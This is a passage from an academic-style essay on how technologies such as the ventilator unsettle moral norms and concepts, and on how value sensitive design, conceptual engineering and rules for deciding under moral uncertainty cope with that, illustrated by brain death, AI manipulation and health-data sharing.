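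However, the claim that moral uncertainty is always harmful seems too strong. The supposed harm is that people do not know their obligations, but someone who is confidently wrong does not know them either. If a technology makes a slave owner doubt that owning people is permissible, he loses only a false belief. Moral uncertainty is more clearly harmful when it replaces knowledge, or when a technology raises a new and urgent question that people have no way to answer, as the ventilator did.

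In practice the accounts give similar advice. Nickel's example is the mass collection of health data, which leaves people unsure whether they have a duty to share their data for research or a right to refuse. Nobody can yet be sure that the change is for the best, so even on the Qualified Harm Account, the technology's promoters risk harming people and should try to prevent the harm, reduce it or compensate for it. But promoters tend to be convinced that their technology is progress, and the qualified view makes it easy for them to discount other people's confusion. They also can't easily give people a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, because philosophers disagree about those rules too.

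### Whether uncertainty is the right explanation

Lane's paper, published in *Philosophy & Technology*, challenges the idea that disruption can be explained by what people do not know. His first objection is that the antagonism, personal risk and effort that Nickel and colleagues associate with disruption are also part of healthy moral inquiry. Scientists make progress partly because rivals defend their theories stubbornly, and moral debate often goes better when people with something at stake take part. If heated, uncomfortable inquiry is normal, it cannot distinguish a disrupted society from a healthy one.

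Lane also objects that Nickel and colleagues treat social disruption as amounting to many individuals being uncertain. He thinks there must be something irreducibly social about it.

He proposes that disruption is the breakdown of "deep agreement", the shared understanding of what counts as using a concept or moral rule correctly. People need this agreement even to disagree productively. For example, two doctors can argue about whether a patient is dead only if they more or less agree on what would show that he is.

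Lane bases this on Wittgenstein's discussion of what it means to follow a rule. Suppose a doctor who has always used the word "dead" correctly sees her first patient on a ventilator. Her earlier cases fit the rules "dead when the heart stops" and "dead when the brain stops" equally well. She cannot discover which rule she has been following by examining her own understanding. If she adopts a further rule to interpret the first, she will need another to interpret that one. According to Lane, her community's agreement on how to apply the word to new cases makes one answer correct.

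This analysis also covers disagreement among people who are each certain. Suppose every doctor in a hospital was sure how to judge death, but half went by the heart and half by the brain. The hospital would have no agreed answer on whether such a patient was dead. The analysis may also apply to social media, where each group has its own firm convictions.

Lane's objection about healthy inquiry is weaker. For Nickel and colleagues, disruption depends on people not knowing which norms to apply, not on how heated the discussion is. They explicitly deny that the dispute over the emissions software was disruptive, even though it was heated. Fisher's complaint that he had no language for his patients is not typical of an ordinary moral argument.

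The ventilator case contained both kinds of problem. Doctors first needed to know whether these patients ever recovered, which they could learn from evidence. In 1968 Schwab reported on 90 patients who had met his criteria, none of whom survived. But doctors could not establish from more cases that someone with a beating heart was already dead. They also needed to agree on what to count as death.

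Lane accepts the surprising consequence that whether a community has responded correctly to a disruption depends on what it eventually agrees on, often in hindsight. This makes it difficult to say that a community has settled on the wrong answer. Lane calls the change in attitudes to homosexuality moral progress and not mere change, but before that change people largely agreed in condemning homosexuality. If agreement makes a response correct, it is unclear why their condemnation was wrong.

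The other is that technologies are only occasions for disruption and do not cause it in a way that anyone could explain or predict. He concedes that this fails one of his five tests for a good account, and says we should expect less from such accounts.

Lane is too pessimistic about predicting how technology will unsettle moral norms. The ventilator kept hearts beating in people without brain function, so doctors who relied on both signs to recognise death were likely to have difficulty. Someone who understood the machine in 1950 could have predicted this difficulty, but not whether doctors would quickly agree on an answer or argue for decades. Lane's scepticism about predicting the response is reasonable.

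Agreement also depends on who can bring it about. Doctors had a profession with journals, symposia and a medical school whose report others were willing to follow. Nickel points out that many new technologies lack such an authoritative and trusted community.

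## Where value specification fails when norms and concepts are unsettled

Designers sometimes need requirements before any trusted community has agreed on new norms. A values hierarchy is then of limited use, because designers derive each level from the one above it and cannot do so if the level above is incomplete.

### Requirements for a ventilator in 1960

Suppose in 1960 a manufacturer asks a design team to write instructions for taking patients off its ventilator. The team must specify who may switch it off, after which tests, and what staff should record. The difficult cases are patients whose hearts are beating but who show no sign of brain function and are not expected to recover. The team has plenty of time and money and interviews everyone VSD recommends.

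The values at the top of the hierarchy cause little trouble. Everyone agrees on respect for life, and most would add compassion for the family. Doctors would disagree about whether fairness to other patients who need the machine is relevant, but this is an ordinary disagreement.

The team then has to say what respect for life means. It might decide that doctors must protect living patients and owe no treatment to the dead. Nobody objects to this rule, but it is unclear whether the heart or the brain determines if a patient counts as living.

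As a result, the team does not know which norm applies to this patient, even though everyone accepts both the norm for the living and the norm for the dead.

| Level | What the team can write | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Respect for life, compassion for the family | Whether fairness to other patients counts |
| Meaning | Protect the living; the dead need no treatment | Whether "living" depends on the heart or the brain |
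| Norms | One norm for living patients, another for dead ones | Which norm applies to this patient |
| Requirements | Who signs the form and what it records | Which test the staff must carry out first |

If the team writes "switch off only after death" and leaves the rest to the hospital, the staff will still need a test for death. If they go by the heart, they can't switch off the machine while it keeps the heart beating, but if they go by the brain, they can switch it off once the patient has no reflexes and a flat EEG. The instructions were needed for patients who meet the brain test while the machine keeps their hearts beating, and the two tests give opposite answers for them.

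Van de Poel's strategies for conflicting values do not help much here. A team cannot weigh the patient's life against other values, or set a minimum level of protection for him, without knowing whether he is alive. Looking for another adequate specification of respect for life also helps little, because the dispute is about which specifications are adequate.

A better-designed ventilator would not solve the problem either. One could be designed to stop every evening unless a doctor restarted it, so that nobody would have to switch it off. Some doctors might find this easier, but they would still not know whether they were letting a patient die or withholding ventilation from someone already dead. Van de Poel acknowledges a criticism that fits this case, that too much focus on technology can lead people to work on solvable problems instead of the real ones.

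An overlapping consensus is more promising. Some doctors might think the patient is dead, and others that he is alive but beyond help. Both groups could accept an instruction to switch off the ventilator after certain tests, and the team could write it without using the word "dead". Pope Pius XII had taken the same approach in 1957.

This would not satisfy a doctor who believes she must prolong every life as long as possible. It also does not work for organ donation, because removing the heart of a living patient kills him. So a team should check whether its requirements depend on what a disputed concept means before it tries to settle that meaning.

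### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

Philosophers of technology call what happened to "dead" a conceptual disruption. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster et al., 2023) defines this as a challenge to a concept's meaning that may lead people to revise the concept, and describes three forms.

In a conceptual gap, people have no suitable concept for something new. For example, if a foetus could develop in an artificial womb, staff would remove the baby after forty weeks. "Birth" does not seem quite the right word for this, because a birth involves two living beings and the removal involves only one. A team that wrote "birth" into the procedures anyway might bring in rules that assume a woman is in labour.

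In a conceptual overlap, more than one existing concept seems to fit. People perceive social robots as alive in some sense, even though they know the robots are not, so both "alive" and "lifeless" seem to apply. This could matter to a designer who has to decide whether a robot should cry out when a child kicks it.

In a conceptual misalignment, a concept seems to fit, but using it conflicts with values that people would hold on reflection. For example, people still call online political debate part of a democracy's public sphere. But on social media, citizens and non-citizens have equal access to debates that shape a country's political agenda, so the public sphere no longer belongs to the people who are supposed to govern themselves through it. The problem is easy to miss because people can still use the term without difficulty.

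Hopster and colleagues accept that people may classify the same case differently. When the neurologist C. Miller Fisher complained that doctors had no language for their ventilated patients, he was describing a gap. But one could also call the case an overlap, since the patients seemed alive judging by their heartbeat and dead judging by their brain. The classification affects what a team should do, because it needs a new concept to fill a gap but only a reason to prefer one existing concept over another to resolve an overlap.

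Sometimes the old concept was never precise. Hopster and colleagues give the example of the boundary between what is inside and outside a person's body. People had little need to draw it exactly until devices such as the artificial womb raised the question of whether a stranger who switches one off violates someone's bodily integrity. A designer cannot answer this question by studying how people used to speak, because they never had to decide exactly where the boundary was.

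Interviews can usefully reveal that people are confused, but they cannot resolve confusion that all the stakeholders share. If the ventilator team asked 100 doctors about a typical patient, 45 might say that he is alive, 40 that he is dead and 15 that they do not know. The team would then know how many doctors prefer each word, but not which word they ought to use.

The method of value dams would make matters worse. If most of the 45 strongly object to switching the machine off, and most of the 40 strongly object to ventilating a corpse, the objections to each option exceed the usual threshold of 7 to 10 per cent. The team would have to discard both options, although the machine must be either on or off.

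Asking people who think in different terms may help. Legal rights for a river, for instance, disrupt the traditional Western idea of a legal person, but Hopster and colleagues think they are much less disruptive to Māori ways of thinking. A team working on river management could learn a concept it lacks from Māori, though it would still have to judge whether the concept suits its purpose. This approach also works only if someone already has a suitable concept, and no culture had long experience of, for example, patients whose hearts were beating only because of a machine.

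Misalignments are the hardest for interviewers to detect because people who use a misaligned concept may not feel confused, whereas doctors knew they were confused about ventilated patients.

### Whether VSD needs an ethical theory

Some critics think VSD needs an explicit ethical theory. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2010 that VSD has no method for telling genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes, and whims". Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, agree and add that without a theory, a team cannot justify favouring one value over another when they conflict.

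In 2012, Borning and Muller made what looks like the opposite complaint, that VSD assumes too much. Friedman and colleagues, including Borning, had claimed that some values are universal, and Borning and Muller wanted to temper this claim. They also objected that VSD researchers often write in an impersonal voice, which gives their moral assumptions more authority than they deserve. According to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Friedman and Hendry have since retreated to saying that VSD has no definitive answer on universal values.

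A method that treats some values as universal without defending them with an ethical theory is open to both complaints. Jacobs and Huldtgren think it does not even matter whether everyone in fact holds these values. If surveys showed that everyone on Earth held a certain value, inferring that they ought to hold it would be what philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy.

They consider three kinds of theory that a team could adopt:

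- **Top-down theories** apply a general principle, such as maximising happiness, to each case. Jacobs and Huldtgren think such principles are often too abstract to determine what anyone should do.
- **Bottom-up approaches** compare a new case with cases on which people have already reached settled judgements. But a team needs some norm to tell it which similarities matter.
- **Mid-level theories** consist of several principles for a particular field, such as respect for autonomy in medicine. Each principle is binding unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation.

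Jacobs and Huldtgren recommend a mid-level theory, partly because people who disagree about the foundations of ethics can often accept the same practical principles. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant may both support respect for autonomy in medical research. They also want the theory to be simple enough for non-ethicists. Their examples of such theories include the four principles of medical ethics and the capability approach, which judges a situation by what people are able to do and be.

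Cenci and Cawthorne also want VSD to have a stronger ethical basis, but they reject starting from a fixed list of universal values. They favour a procedural ethics based on the economist Amartya Sen's version of the capability approach, in which as many interested parties as possible choose and rank the values through public deliberation.

Van de Poel suggests instead that the opposing criticisms arise because Design for Values has to work amid disagreement and moral uncertainty. If so, tying the method to one moral theory seems undesirable.

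The ventilator case tests these positions. In 1960, a utilitarian who cared only about experiences would have said that keeping the patient's heart beating did him no good if he would never experience anything again, whether or not he was alive. But the same reasoning would allow surgeons to take his organs even if he was alive, provided this did not harm anyone else. Most surgeons at the time would have rejected the theory rather than accept that conclusion.

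The patient resembles a corpse because his brain does not work, but he also resembles a living person in a coma because his heart still works. The team cannot use the bottom-up approach to decide which resemblance matters, because that decision requires the norm they are looking for.

The four principles of medical ethics do little better at settling whether the patient on the ventilator is dead. "Do no harm" protects him only if there is still someone to harm. Jacobs and Huldtgren say that people often choose mid-level principles by examining moral judgements they already hold in a field. A mid-level theory therefore works best where norms are fairly stable. In 1960 the ventilator had just unsettled the norms, and doctors had few settled judgements about such patients.

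Still, the Pope's appeal to the ordinary means of preserving life, which is roughly a mid-level principle, did help doctors who accepted his authority decide when they could stop treatment. Public deliberation of the kind Cenci and Cawthorne recommend might have given more legitimacy to an answer about when a patient is dead, but the participants would first have had to find that answer.

Van de Poel is right that basing the whole method on one moral theory would not have solved the problem. But his reply is a less convincing answer to Manders-Huits, because a team still has to defend the values it chooses, even when it is uncertain about some values. A team can reject a customer's wish to discriminate by race without knowing which moral theory is true, but it should be able to explain why it does so.

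### Revising the concept on purpose

If people lack the right concept, they can try to make one. Philosophers call the deliberate design and revision of concepts conceptual engineering. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, want it to become a regular part of Design for Values. They think designers have mostly chosen among existing conceptions and overlooked that they might need a new one.

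One of their examples concerns autonomous weapons, which select or attack targets without direct human control. Suppose a team accepts that someone must be responsible for what such a weapon does, and that responsibility requires control. The philosopher Robert Sparrow takes control to mean being able to causally influence the outcome directly, which an autonomous weapon rules out. Johannes Himmelreich proposes instead that a commander has control if, in all relevantly similar situations, the attack would happen if she ordered it and would not happen if she did not. The team cannot build an acceptable weapon on Sparrow's conception, but might be able to on Himmelreich's.

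To decide such cases, Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven recommend asking what people need the concept for. The work has three phases:

1. **Discovery.** The team finds out what function the concept has now. It can study the concept's history or start from a typical case. The philosopher Miranda Fricker did the latter for blame. She started with someone telling another person that he has wronged her, and concluded that blame serves to make wrongdoers see things partly from the victim's point of view.
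2. **Justification.** The team asks whether the concept ought to have this function. A concept might, for instance, help people to discriminate.
3. **Construction.** The team looks for the conception that fulfils the function best. It can keep an existing one, borrow one from another field or create a new one.

They illustrate the phases with a non-profit organisation that wants its social network to respect users' freedom. Freedom could mean that nothing external obstructs the users, or that they control their own lives. But Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven think neither meaning captures what is wrong with the big platforms, which have great power over their users even when they choose not to exercise it. So they borrow the idea of freedom as non-domination from political philosophy. In this sense, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could withdraw his kindness at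 any time. To give users this freedom, the network should be decentralised so that no single company has such power.

This is a good argument for noticing power that nobody is currently using. However, Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven skip the discovery phase and assume that the function of calling someone free is to indicate that she stands in a desirable relation to the powerful. Their result depends heavily on this assumption, which makes non-domination almost certain to be the better conception. If the function were to indicate whether anything prevents her from acting, the absence of obstacles would be better.

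Concepts can also have several functions. Before ventilators, doctors used the end of the heartbeat to judge when to stop treatment, and families used it to know when to start mourning. A conception of death based on the brain may suit doctors better, but a family may find it hard to mourn someone whose chest is still rising and falling. A team looking for the conception that best fulfils the function must still decide whose purpose should come first. The team might do better to use two terms, one for when treatment may stop and another for death.

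Another objection is that conceptual engineers change the subject. The philosopher P. F. Strawson criticized Rudolf Carnap on these grounds for wanting to replace vague terms with precise ones. Hopster and colleagues answer with the example of Pluto. After better instruments revealed many similar objects, astronomers had to accept hundreds of planets or redefine "planet". They chose a new definition that excluded Pluto. Hopster and colleagues agree that this changed the subject, but think the new subject was better for science.

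Astronomers lost little when they redefined "planet," but redefining "dead" can weaken a moral norm. The rule "take organs only from the dead" protects people only as long as "dead" covers the right patients. If doctors widen the definition, the rule keeps its wording but protects fewer people. That may be justified, but it requires a moral argument about the patients who lose protection, not just a better definition.

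Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual engineering and philosophy of technology*, think the main purpose of conceptual engineering after a disruption is to keep concepts working, not to improve them. Even this more modest aim requires deciding which of a concept's functions to preserve.

### What counts as manipulation

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, shows how difficult it can be to choose a conception. Generative AI can produce persuasive messages for millions of people, and a team that wants to prevent it from manipulating them has to know what manipulation is.

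Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and tells her, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". Whether this is manipulation depends on the conception:

| Manipulation is influence that... | Is the message manipulative? | A case that causes difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| is hidden from the person | Probably not, unless the use of her purchase history is hidden | Buyers see through an estate agent's trick of baking cookies before a viewing |
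| bypasses rational deliberation | Yes, if the shame works without her thinking about it | People reasonably believe a reliable witness without much thought |
| someone intends as a trick | Only if someone meant to cause a mistaken belief or an inappropriate feeling | Software automatically picks a website design that traps customers |
| aims to be effective, not to reveal reasons | Yes, if the system chose shame simply because it works | A candidate dresses up for a job interview |

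If manipulation is hidden influence, the company could solve most of the problem with a notice explaining what the assistant does. Klenk prefers to conceive of manipulation as influence that is indifferent to whether it reveals reasons. A notice would then not be enough, and the company would have to change how the system chooses its messages, for example by having it explain what is unhealthy about the meal.

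Automated systems make the choice more urgent because a system that learns which messages increase sales may affect people as a swindler does, without anyone intending to deceive them. Klenk thinks the trickery conception misses such cases, while the indifference conception can cover them because it allows for judging a message by its function and not only by someone's intention.

But the indifference conception may be too broad. When Klenk criticises another account, he uses a well-dressed job candidate as an example of harmless influence. Yet a candidate may choose a suit because it makes a good impression, not because it gives the employer a reason to hire him. A defender could reply that the suit does reveal a reason, namely that he takes the job seriously. If that is enough to make the influence harmless, a company could probably find some reason that its most effective advertisement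 reveals.

One could combine several conceptions of manipulation and treat an influence as manipulative if it meets any of them. Klenk notes that this catches more cases but can also inherit each conception's mistakes. It would also give designers a confusing task, since a notice may prevent hidden influence but do nothing about emotional pressure.

Klenk distinguishes two standards for choosing a conception of manipulation. On the narrow standard, a good conception covers all cases of manipulation and nothing else. On the broad standard, the conception's practical and moral effects also matter. For example, defining manipulation as necessarily hidden may lead people to conclude that potential victims should learn to spot it, when regulating manipulators would be better. Klenk leaves open how to weigh the two standards, and doubts that anyone yet has a real theory of how to make the choice.

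### Who gets to revise a concept

Astronomers could redefine "planet" through their international union, although Pluto's reclassification upset many other people. Far more depends on the definitions of "death", "freedom" and "manipulation", and no profession has the authority to change them. Hopster and colleagues ask whether experts alone should redefine such concepts, and how the people who use a concept come to adopt the new version.

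A design team can avoid part of this problem by defining a term for its own project only. Its requirements might state that "manipulation means influence that the user cannot detect", for example. The team then doesn't need the authority to decide what the word means elsewhere. However, a widely used product can spread its makers' definition. If an app openly shames its millions of users but carries a notice that it is "free from manipulation", some of them will conclude that open shaming is not manipulation.

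Companies also benefit from some definitions more than others. A company that sells advertising would probably prefer the hidden-influence conception, because a notice is cheap and leaves the advertisements as effective as before. An arms manufacturer would prefer Himmelreich's conception of control to Sparrow's, since Sparrow's would rule out its product. Himmelreich may still be right, but the manufacturer's engineers are poorly placed to judge that.

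In *Ethics and Values in Design*, Donia and Shaw (2021) reviewed 18 approaches to ethics in design and found none that treated designers as having little power over the result. They classify VSD as assuming that designers have a lot of power, because it expects them to identify the relevant values and build them in. In practice, designers often work under corporate pressure. Donia and Shaw also mention the danger of ethics washing, in which a company signals concern about ethics without acting on it. A conveniently chosen concept would make this easier, because the company could truthfully say that it had designed for the value.

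The broad standard increases the risk because, if practicality is a legitimate reason for choosing a conception, a company can present what is good for sales as what is practical to build. A team could reduce this risk by asking people outside the company to settle what the concept is for before anyone knows which conceptions the product would satisfy. It could also publish the requirements each rival conception would impose, so critics can see which ones the company avoided.

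Such precautions would have helped the Harvard committee. Murray, its transplant surgeon, may have been right to call the patients dead, but his field also needed their organs.

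## Making design decisions under moral uncertainty

A team may have to choose a design before anyone has settled the moral question, even if it has no commercial interest in the answer. Philosophers have proposed rules for such decisions. Someone who uses one takes her own moral doubts as given and works out what to do despite them.

The mass collection of health data, Nickel's present-day example of moral disruption, requires design decisions under moral uncertainty. Hospitals share patients' files and scans with private companies, which may combine them with data from health apps, for instance to guide people with chronic illnesses. This might improve health on average, but it may also lead to leaks and injustice. The commercial interests make it hard to tell whether patients are helping medicine or supplying a product. A system may also misclassify members of marginalised groups because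 it has less data about them.

People repeatedly have to decide whether to share their data. They are unsure whether they are obliged to share it, and whether anyone owes them something in return.

### Rules for choosing between moral views

Suppose a team is designing a national system for patient records. It can share everyone's data with researchers by default, share only the data of patients who opt in, or collect nothing for research. The team takes two moral views seriously. On the solidarity view, patients owe one another help with research. On the control view, using people's data without their agreement is seriously wrong. The team has a credence, or degree of confidence, of 0.6 in the solidarity view and 0.4 in the control view. The invented scores show how good each option would be if each view were correct.

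| Option | Solidarity view (0.6) | Control view (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default sharing | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Opt-in | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |
| No collection | 0 | 8 | 3.2 |

The simplest rule is to follow the most credible view, which here means default sharing. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reject this rule, partly because its result depends on how finely one divides the views. Suppose the team realizes that the solidarity view has two versions, which differ only on what companies may charge for the resulting drugs, and gives each a credence of 0.3. Default sharing is still best on both versions. But the control view is now the most credible single view, so under this rule the team would have to collect nothing, even though it has learned nothing relevant to the choice.

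The team could instead pick the option that is most likely to be best. That option is default sharing however the team divides the views, but this rule does not account for how bad default sharing would be if the control view were correct. MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness, where "choiceworthiness" means the strength of the moral reasons for an option. The team multiplies an option's score under each view by its credence in that view, then adds the results. Default sharing gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, and opt-in has the highest total.

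The team would be choosing opt-in knowing that it is not the best option on either view. MacAskill and colleagues defend such choices with the example of Susan, who can give a drug to a human or a chimpanzee, or split it between them, but is unsure whether the chimpanzee's welfare matters. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views. Giving all of it to one patient would be extremely wrong if she had picked the wrong view, so splitting it seems sensible.

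They also argue that people should treat moral doubt like doubt about facts. Suppose Sophie is certain that she must not eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She may not know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be bizarre if she had to find out which before she could decide how cautious to be.

The team does not need exact credences to use this rule. With these scores, opt-in has the highest expected value for any credence in the solidarity view between 0.4 and about 0.86.

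A more serious difficulty is fanaticism, in which an improbable view dominates the calculation because its stakes are very high. Suppose the team gives 1 per cent credence to a view on which any collection of health data scores −2,000. That takes 20 points off both default sharing and opt-in, so the team would collect nothing, despite being 99 per cent confident that the view is false. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) argues that expected choiceworthiness is unsuitable for this reason, and proposes combining moral views by methods that economists and political theorists use to combine people's preferences.

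One such method treats the views as voters. It is also useful when a view only ranks the options. Kant thought murder worse than lying, and lying worse than failing to help someone, but it probably makes no sense to ask how much worse. MacAskill and colleagues favour the Borda Rule here. In the rule's simplest form, an option gets one point for every option that a view ranks below it. The team weights these points by its credence in the view and adds them up across views. Default sharing gets 1.2 points, opt-in 1.0 and no collection 0.8.

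The result can depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose someone suggests paying patients to opt in, which the team would never adopt. Both views rank this below ordinary opt-in but above their last choice. Ordinary opt-in now gets 2.0 points and default sharing 1.8, so the winner has changed. MacAskill and colleagues know of this objection but still think the Borda Rule is the best default when views provide only rankings.

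### Moral views without a common scale

The expected values in the table depend on the assumption that a point on the solidarity view is worth as much as a point on the control view. Suppose the team divides all the control view's scores by ten, to get −2, 0.4 and 0.8. The options stay in the same order, and the gap between default sharing and opt-in is still six times the gap between opt-in and no collection, so someone who holds the control view could accept either set of scores as a description of her view. But the expected values are now 5.2 for default sharing, 3.76 for opt-in and 0.32 for no collection, so the team would share everyone's data.

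Some philosophers conclude that comparing how much is at stake according to different moral views is meaningless, and that people can only follow the view they find most credible. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people make such comparisons all the time. They point out that we understand the claim that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong while Jane thinks it is an abomination.

Two views are easiest to compare when they differ on a single issue. If both sides agree about how bad it is for a patient to die because research came too late, the team can use one such death as a unit and ask how many would be as bad as sharing everyone's data without consent.

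Sometimes even this does not work. Suppose that on ordinary morality killing someone scores −1,000 and letting someone die scores −1. Someone who sees no moral difference between the two might score both at −1,000 or both at −1. A doctor deciding in 1955 whether to switch off a ventilator would have had a strong reason for caution if she took the −1,000 version seriously, but hardly any if she considered only the −1 version.

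If no comparison is possible, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting. The team rescales each view's scores so that they are equally spread out, then weights them by its credence in that view. In the example, opt-in gets 0.31, default sharing 0.12 and no collection −0.43, and dividing the control view's original scores by ten would not change these results. Variance voting does not measure how much is at stake on each view. Giving the views an equal say, apart from the difference in credence, is a judgement about fairness.

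For the same decision, the Borda Rule favours default sharing and variance voting favours opt-in. MacAskill and colleagues would say that the right rule depends on how much information the views provide. This is reasonable in theory, but the handling of millions of patients' records could then depend on whether the designers think the control view implies how much worse default sharing is, or only that it is worse.

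The team can still use the calculation to find out how much the scale matters. Opt-in remains best unless the team divides the control view's scores by more than 4 or multiplies them by more than 2.25. The team can then debate whether the stakes could plausibly differ that much, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

### Whether the rules settle anything

Nickel describes a simpler rule that needs no numbers. A doctor must either withdraw a ventilator or leave it on, and does not know which is permissible. If we assume that she is not in a situation where everything she could do is wrong, there are three possibilities:

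| Option | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 | Possibility 3 | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the ventilator | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Leave it on | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible |

Under the permissive rule, the doctor may choose any option if each one might be permissible and might be impermissible. The rule might spare a conscientious doctor some blame, but it does not help her choose. It also ignores probabilities, so it would let her withdraw the ventilator even if she were 99 per cent confident that this was wrong.

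Nickel doubts that any of these rules removes moral uncertainty in practice. Philosophers have proposed contradictory rules and still disagree about them. *Accounting for Context* (2026) identifies a class of rules that, when combined with certain ways of adjusting credences to the context, can favour one option even though another is better on every view. Defenders can reply that most rules agree in easy cases, such as when one option is better on some views and no worse on the others, but a design team hardly needs a rule for such cases.

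Nickel also objects that the rules are not part of our moral practices. Other people might think that a doctor who relied on one had acted, or at least reasoned, wrongly. Practices can change, though, and a team that publishes its credences and scores at least lets critics see which assumptions determine the result.

However, the rules in *Moral Uncertainty* are for a decision-maker who is unsure what to think, and a design team also decides for people with firm moral views. If a patient believes that nobody may use her data without her consent, the designers' credence of only 0.4 in her view gives her no reason to accept default sharing.

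Nickel's most fundamental objection is that the rules are even more uncertain than the questions they are supposed to settle. Someone who does not know whether to withdraw a ventilator would also have to decide between expected choiceworthiness and the permissive rule.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that a person could be uncertain about morality, about what to do when uncertain about morality, and so on without end. They answer that nobody can have infinitely many doubts, and sketch a theory on which she follows the rule at the lowest level where she is not uncertain. This avoids the regress but gives her little help, because they count her as "not uncertain" about a rule she has never considered, so she might have to follow one she has never heard of.

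Their better reply is that everyone who acts under moral uncertainty follows some principle, even if it is only "do as you see fit". If a design team refuses to weigh the moral views, its manager's view will probably prevail. The rules help a team see this, and see which disagreements affect the decision, even if Nickel is right that the rules cannot determine with confidence what the team should do.

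The rules also require a list of options and a list of views, and conceptual disruption may leave a team without either. Nickel and colleagues point out that moral uncertainty sometimes comes from a missing concept. Before the concept of brain death existed, a doctor could not have assigned a credence to the view that her patient was brain dead.

MacAskill and colleagues can partly answer this objection because they allow a "view" to be a single consideration rather than a complete moral theory. A doctor who hesitated between judging death by the heart and by the brain could give each view a credence of 0.5. This works when two existing concepts compete, but not when there is a conceptual gap. She could reserve some credence for views that nobody has thought of, but she could not use those views to score her options.

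### Uncertainty as vagueness

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) treat uncertainty about norms as vagueness, like the uncertainty about how many grains of sand make a heap, and think that rules like expected choiceworthiness misunderstand the problem. Under these rules, one of any two options must be better, or the two must be equally good. They instead adopt the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that options can be "on a par", meaning that they matter about equally but differ so much in kind that they are neither better, worse nor exactly equal. On this view, someone who faces such a hard choice has to decide what she will stand for.

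One example is Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition software. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photographs of members of Congress with photographs of people under arrest. The ACLU reported that a disproportionate share of the false matches, 40 per cent, were for people of colour. It concluded that the software was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such tasks.

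Dobbe and colleagues argue that both sides wanted the software to be safe but meant different things by "safe". Amazon judged the software by what the company had agreed with its customers, and the ACLU judged it by whether it protected vulnerable communities. Further tests could show how often the software makes mistakes at each threshold, but they couldn't settle whose standard should count.

In a longer version of the paper, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) distinguish normative uncertainty, where there is something to learn, from normative indeterminacy, where no standard or consensus exists yet. This is an improvement because the two call for different responses. If the designers of the patient records system do not know what patients want, they can ask the patients, but people have to create a norm for what patients owe to research if no accepted one exists.

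MacAskill and colleagues could reply that a person can have credences about what the norm ought to be, even if no norm exists yet. But they acknowledge that philosophers still need to work out how to decide when some options are incomparable. Dobbe and colleagues want designers to give people channels for dissent throughout development, but they don't explain how much dissent should be enough to change a design.

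### Agreeing on requirements without agreeing on values

If a team cannot calculate an answer, it can look for an overlapping consensus on requirements, as Van de Poel recommends. In the health-data case, people on both sides might agree that insurers and employers should get none of the data, and that patients should be able to see who has used their data and to change their minds. Those who value solidarity may want these safeguards to maintain public trust in research, while those who value control may want them for the patients' own sake.

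They would probably still disagree about the default. The team could try to avoid the disagreement by asking every patient to choose at registration, with neither answer preselected. Supporters of control might accept this readily, but supporters of solidarity might accept it only if they expected most patients to agree.

In an overlapping consensus, the participants make the decision, so the outcome depends heavily on who chooses them. Patients who need a treatment that does not exist yet have to wait during the discussions, and they may be too ill to take part. A deadline limits the wait, but if missing it means that no data is collected, opponents of data collection have less reason to compromise.

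Deliberation can also change what people think the right norm is. A profession may be able to organise such deliberation for its own members. Nickel reports Baker's view that the American Medical Association could have dealt with the moral uncertainty over ventilators and scarce kidney dialysis but failed to act in time. According to Baker, people outside the profession then took over the discussion, and this is how bioethics began.

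No such profession is in charge of health data, since doctors, software companies, researchers and insurers all have some say. A government could ask a panel of citizens to deliberate, but it would still have to decide what to do with their advice. Meanwhile, hospitals and companies would go on sharing data under the existing rules, so a slow discussion would harm patients who object to the sharing as well as those who hope for new treatments.

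### Starting with something the team can undo

Nickel suggests handling moral uncertainty the way people manage very uncertain hazards, through resilience, hazard reduction and policies that are stable but flexible. This gives design teams a reason to begin with the option that is easiest to reverse.

In the health-data case, a team that starts with opt-in can switch to default sharing later, but one that starts with default sharing cannot retrieve data that companies have already copied. Opt-in is also fairly value-robust, since it has a positive score on both views. These are better reasons to choose opt-in than its expected value of 5.2, because they do not depend on a common scale.

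Another advantage of a limited introduction is that it produces evidence. People who actually have to decide may raise questions that did not come up in interviews. For instance, patients might wonder whether they may share genetic data that also reveals something about their siblings.

With opt-in, the organisers decide whether and how to begin, and each volunteer decides whether she will take part. This caution harms other patients if lower participation delays a useful discovery. The volunteers may also be unrepresentative. If members of marginalised groups trust the health system less and therefore volunteer less often, the system will continue to misclassify them, and the caution will harm them most.

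Some decisions cannot be tried on a small scale first. A hospital can test a ventilator policy on one ward, but each patient's machine is either on or off, and switching it off is usually irreversible. Leaving it on while the doctors think keeps that choice open, but it prevents the family from mourning and may deprive another patient of the machine.

### Delay and refusal

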